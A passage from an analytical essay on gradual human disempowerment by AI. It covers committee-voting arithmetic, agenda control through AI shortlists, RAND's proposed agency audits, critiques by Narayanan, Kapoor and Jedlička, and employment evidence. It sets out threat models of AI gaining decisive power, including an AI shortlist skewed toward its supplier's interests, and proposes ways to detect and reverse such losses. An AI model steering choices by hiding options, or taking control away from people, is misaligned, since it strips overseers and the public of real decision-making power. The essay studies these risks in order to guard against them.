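| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI member has a larger effect than its single seat suggests, because it leaves people with only four of the ten ways to win that they had without AI. With two AI members, people can still overrule them, but only if all three people agree. With three, the AI members can win by themselves and people no longer can.

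The table treats the AI members as independent, but copies of one model are not. Suppose the committee has two AI members that always vote alike and three people who each vote by tossing a coin. Although people hold a majority of the seats, the copies lose only when all three people oppose them, which happens one time in eight, so they win 87.5 per cent of the time. Each person is on the winning side 62.5 per cent of the time.

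Moon and Boudreaux identify three routes by which people lose influence. The table illustrates *AI enfranchisement*, in which AI systems gain decision-making power and change who belongs to the decisive groups. The minimal coalitions still have three members each, so the change is visible only in their composition. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part. If the committee abolished two seats and left three people, any two could win, and the number of minimal coalitions would fall from ten to three. Everyone in these coalitions would still be human, but each coalition would have two members instead of three.

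The third route is agenda control. Suppose an AI system reads 100 proposals and sends the committee a shortlist of three. All five members are human, and so all ten minimal coalitions consist of people, but no coalition can choose any of the 97 proposals the members never see. If ten of the 100 proposals would benefit the company that supplied the software, and all three on the shortlist come from those ten, the company benefits whichever one the committee chooses. A random shortlist would come entirely from those ten about once in 1,350 times.

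The committee can check the shortlist with little effort by asking for ten of the 97 rejected proposals at random. If 20 of the 97 are better than anything on the shortlist, the sample will include at least one of them about 91 per cent of the time. If only one is better, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The check is therefore much more likely to catch a badly skewed shortlist than a single omission, and it works only if the members can recognise a better proposal.

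According to Moon and Boudreaux, this erosion has a formal end state, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. One AI system that decided everything would fit that description, but so would a human dictator. By itself, the description even fits a five-person committee that requires unanimity, since its only decisive coalition is the whole committee. Anyone who uses the end state as a warning therefore has to check who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions remain.

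### What the RAND model can be used for

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why it would be hard for people to regain control once they had lost it to AI. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. He thinks people might not notice the loss at the time, because giving up each decision could feel like a relief.

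He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. A low override rate is ambiguous, as it is in military targeting, because it may only mean that the recommendations were good. The other two measures are easier to interpret. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new model affects human decision-making, much as existing tests assess whether it could help with a cyberattack.

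Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. In the committee, requiring at least three of the five members to be human would let the humans win a vote together and prevent the AI members from winning one without human support. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could return to human decisions. For instance, a hospital could run a ward for a day without its AI tools and record what went wrong.

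The model is more useful for a committee than for a market, where nobody votes. It also takes some care to apply within a company, because a proper count of who decides has to include the people who can change the rules. When the software company that wanted to double its output let AI approve some code changes, AI systems could write a change and put it into use without any person agreeing to it. That looks like an all-AI decisive coalition, but the managers could have withdrawn the permission the next morning.

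### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the third and fourth premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy, but over decades. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers, which took a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and laws change more slowly than models do.

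Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain in control. As machines took over physical work, many people moved to operating and supervising machines, and they think more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking its work. A supervisor can limit what a system has access to, audit samples, and install automatic cut-offs instead of reading every output. In their view, the market rewards control because a company that can't control its AI will find it too unreliable to be worth using.

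The software studies partly support the critics, since Demirer and colleagues found that releases grew much more slowly than code because of the human work they required. But the company with the productivity mandate changed much faster than the factories did, handing most of its coding and much of its review to AI in little more than a year. Its example shows how quickly an organisation can change when it faces few obstacles, but hospitals or courts may well take decades to change as much.

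Kulveit and colleagues describe where they think competition leads but set no date, so a slow spread of AI would not refute them. It would give people more time to notice and respond, which could change the outcome. The claim that markets reward control challenges their argument more directly, but it covers mainly the kind of control that a company wants. A landlord wants rent software that reliably earns him more, and he gains nothing if tenants can influence it. Even if every firm in a market has its AI firmly under control, everyone else can still lose influence.

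### Whether people would fight back

Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both describe societies sliding towards disaster without much opposition. He says the feedback loops in these scenarios only make matters worse, whereas in history people who were losing out have often organised to stop it. He therefore considers the scenarios technologically deterministic.

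His examples begin with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. His current examples include hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to spoil training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on AI. He thinks resistance could grow because AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy to it.

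People's feelings about AI could lead them to defend it or to resist it. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with warm, touchable robots that couldn't speak, and used them for comfort while their mothers were away. A generation that grew up with such companions might defend them. Other people might resent systems that watched and corrected them, since psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to regain it.

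He also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union regulates markets heavily and protects workers, China's government tightly controls AI companies and public debate, and the United States leaves companies mostly free. Early decisions can also last a long time. Britain settled a dispute over railway track widths by law in 1846, and the Union victory in the American Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others. Countries that make different early choices about AI may therefore stay different.

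Jedlička's most original idea is the *social singularity*, a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. But if many people predict that AI will take control, they could also act to stop it and so make the prediction false. The AI companies' pauses in 2026 were a small example of this, although most of the pauses also followed actual break-ins.

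### Resistance by people who are no longer needed

Several of Jedlička's examples fit the argument he criticises. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. The screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because studios could not make good programmes without them. A union of writers whom studios had replaced would have much less. The Luddites were losing this kind of leverage, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of their revolt was often short-lived. He reports that Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution only briefly and assume that security forces equipped with AI could contain it.

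A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let I be people's influence, from 0 to 1. Suppose that each year AI takes away 10 per cent of what remains, while opposition wins back 8 per cent of what people have lost. Then

I(next) = 0.9 × I + 0.08 × (1 − I),

and influence settles at about 0.44. People lose more than half of it but keep the rest indefinitely. Now suppose that the strength of the opposition depends on how much influence people still have:

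I(next) = 0.9 × I + 0.08 × I × (1 − I).

This time influence keeps falling towards zero, because every loss weakens the opposition too. If the opposition can win back 20 per cent at first instead of 8, influence settles at 0.5 even in the second case.

The two equations express most of the disagreement, although nobody knows the real numbers and influence isn't a single quantity. Jedlička is right that a scenario with no opposition is incomplete. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that opposition helps most while employers and governments still need people, so it matters whether people act early. The second equation also seems incomplete, because people in resource-rich states have sometimes overthrown their rulers despite having little economic leverage.

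Differences between countries could also work for or against human control. A country that keeps people in charge could become an example or a refuge, but it could also fall behind rivals that don't, as states without chariots once did. Jedlička himself thinks the gradual scenario might play out for years before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He offers his mechanisms as additional possible futures and doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

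### Shareholders and AI advisers

Some readers accept much of the argument but expect a different outcome. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Gradual disempowerment*, one reader asks when the effects would amount to human disempowerment rather than just a concentration of power. Shareholders already know little about what their companies do, yet they receive the profits. The reader expects that if AI ran every company, shareholders would keep receiving most of the surplus, so people would still hold the wealth, though very unequally.

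This objection identifies a real gap. If a few thousand owners directed the economy through obedient machines, humanity as a whole would still have control, but nearly everyone would have lost it. For people without shares, this may feel much like humanity losing control altogether. The measure in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also doesn't specify how influence is divided among people.

Owners would also depend more on the state. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has nothing to fall back on if the government stops enforcing her property rights. Owners could also keep their legal title but lose control. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. The comparison with gradual loss of influence is imperfect, because English kings lost power partly by force.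 Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649 and drove out James II in 1688. Later kings gave up power peacefully partly because they remembered what had happened to those who refused.

Davidson makes a related objection. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either need AI that doesn't do what its owners want, or end with power concentrated in a few people. If owners had honest and capable AI advisers, the advisers could warn them before they lost control, and presumably the owners would listen. However, advice doesn't solve a coordination problem. Amodei and Altman already knew the race was dangerous, and they still say that neither company can slow it alone. Advice would help more in cases where people fail to see where a series of convenient decisions leads.

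Kulveit responds that his critics answer a worry about one institution by relying on another. When told that workers will lose economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state may stop caring, they say that democratic culture will prevent that, and then that economic policy can protect culture. He finds each reply reasonable but says that all three protections depend on society needing people.

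The protections are much more likely to all fail if their failures share a cause. If each protection has a 20 per cent chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If a single cause makes them all fail together, the chance is 20 per cent. Kulveit makes a good case that the protections share a cause, but he hasn't shown how closely they are linked. Courts, for example, enforce many rights of people who have no economic value to anyone.

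He also suspects that AI researchers avoid the subject because their institutions have no use for it. Several commenters give simpler explanations. Some think the scenario involves too many uncertain steps, or that AI will advance too fast for anything gradual to happen. One commenter would find the argument more convincing if its supporters described in detail what a particular state might look like in five years. That request is fair, because a detailed forecast is much easier to test than a general warning about drift.

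### What the employment figures show

The third premise is the easiest to test now. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records covering millions of American workers for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. In an August 2026 update, they put the young workers' gap at 19 per cent and found no widespread displacement.

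The gap may have other causes. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and those cuts often affect beginners first. The researchers tried to rule out these explanations by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that applies equally to all of a firm's staff but not of a cause that affects young programmers more than their colleagues.

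Even if AI caused the whole gap, this would only weakly support the third premise, which concerns people in general and not only beginners in a few office jobs. An economy that hires fewer junior programmers still needs nurses, electricians and senior programmers. The result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI changes some work first and most work slowly. It would also be likely early on if Kulveit and colleagues were right, so it can't yet show which view is right.

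It is a concern that the affected workers are young, because firms usually train their experts by giving beginners simple work. A firm that stops hiring beginners in 2026 may have few people in 2040 who could take over from its AI. Boudreaux's second reason why a loss might be irreversible would then apply, even in a sector where human employment had looked healthy for years.

### Evidence for and against

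Better evidence would have to cover more than employment. The table lists observations that would make premises two through five more or less believable. It leaves out the first premise, which depends partly on what someone means by serving people well.

| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Societies serve people because they need them | Governments spend less on schools and health as AI brings in more of their revenue | Governments that no longer rely on taxes from wages treat citizens as well as before |
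| AI removes the need | Employment and pay fall in most occupations and age groups, and new jobs don't make up for it | Losses stay within a few occupations, or displaced workers find comparable work |
| Competition punishes caution | Organisations that keep people in charge steadily lose customers or territory | They keep up, because customers or courts reward them for it |
| Losses feed each other | Places that lose jobs first go on to have weaker unions and less responsive governments | People who lose jobs use their votes to win new protections |

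The last row matters most for the dispute with Jedlička, because it compares the two kinds of feedback directly. Researchers could start on it soon by comparing regions where young people's employment has fallen by different amounts. They would need to follow elections and laws for several years, because a quick political reaction might fade.

Another test is whether organisations that have handed decisions to AI can return them to people, though hardly any seem to have tried. If most attempts succeeded within weeks, people could experiment with AI and correct their mistakes. If most failed, there would be reason to worry well before a large share of jobs had disappeared.

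### The four questions

In the scenario, companies, governments and individuals all pursue their own aims, and AI serves those aims well, but nobody chooses the combined result. AI systems would set more and more of the options, and people might not know which options had been left out. A person could refuse any single step in time, but would fall behind those who took it. Whether people could stop the whole process depends on whether they organise while employers and governments still need them. Most people would presumably find a permanent loss of influence unacceptable, but they could not reverse it. So far the evidence shows early losses for some young workers, but nothing that a determined electorate couldn't undo.
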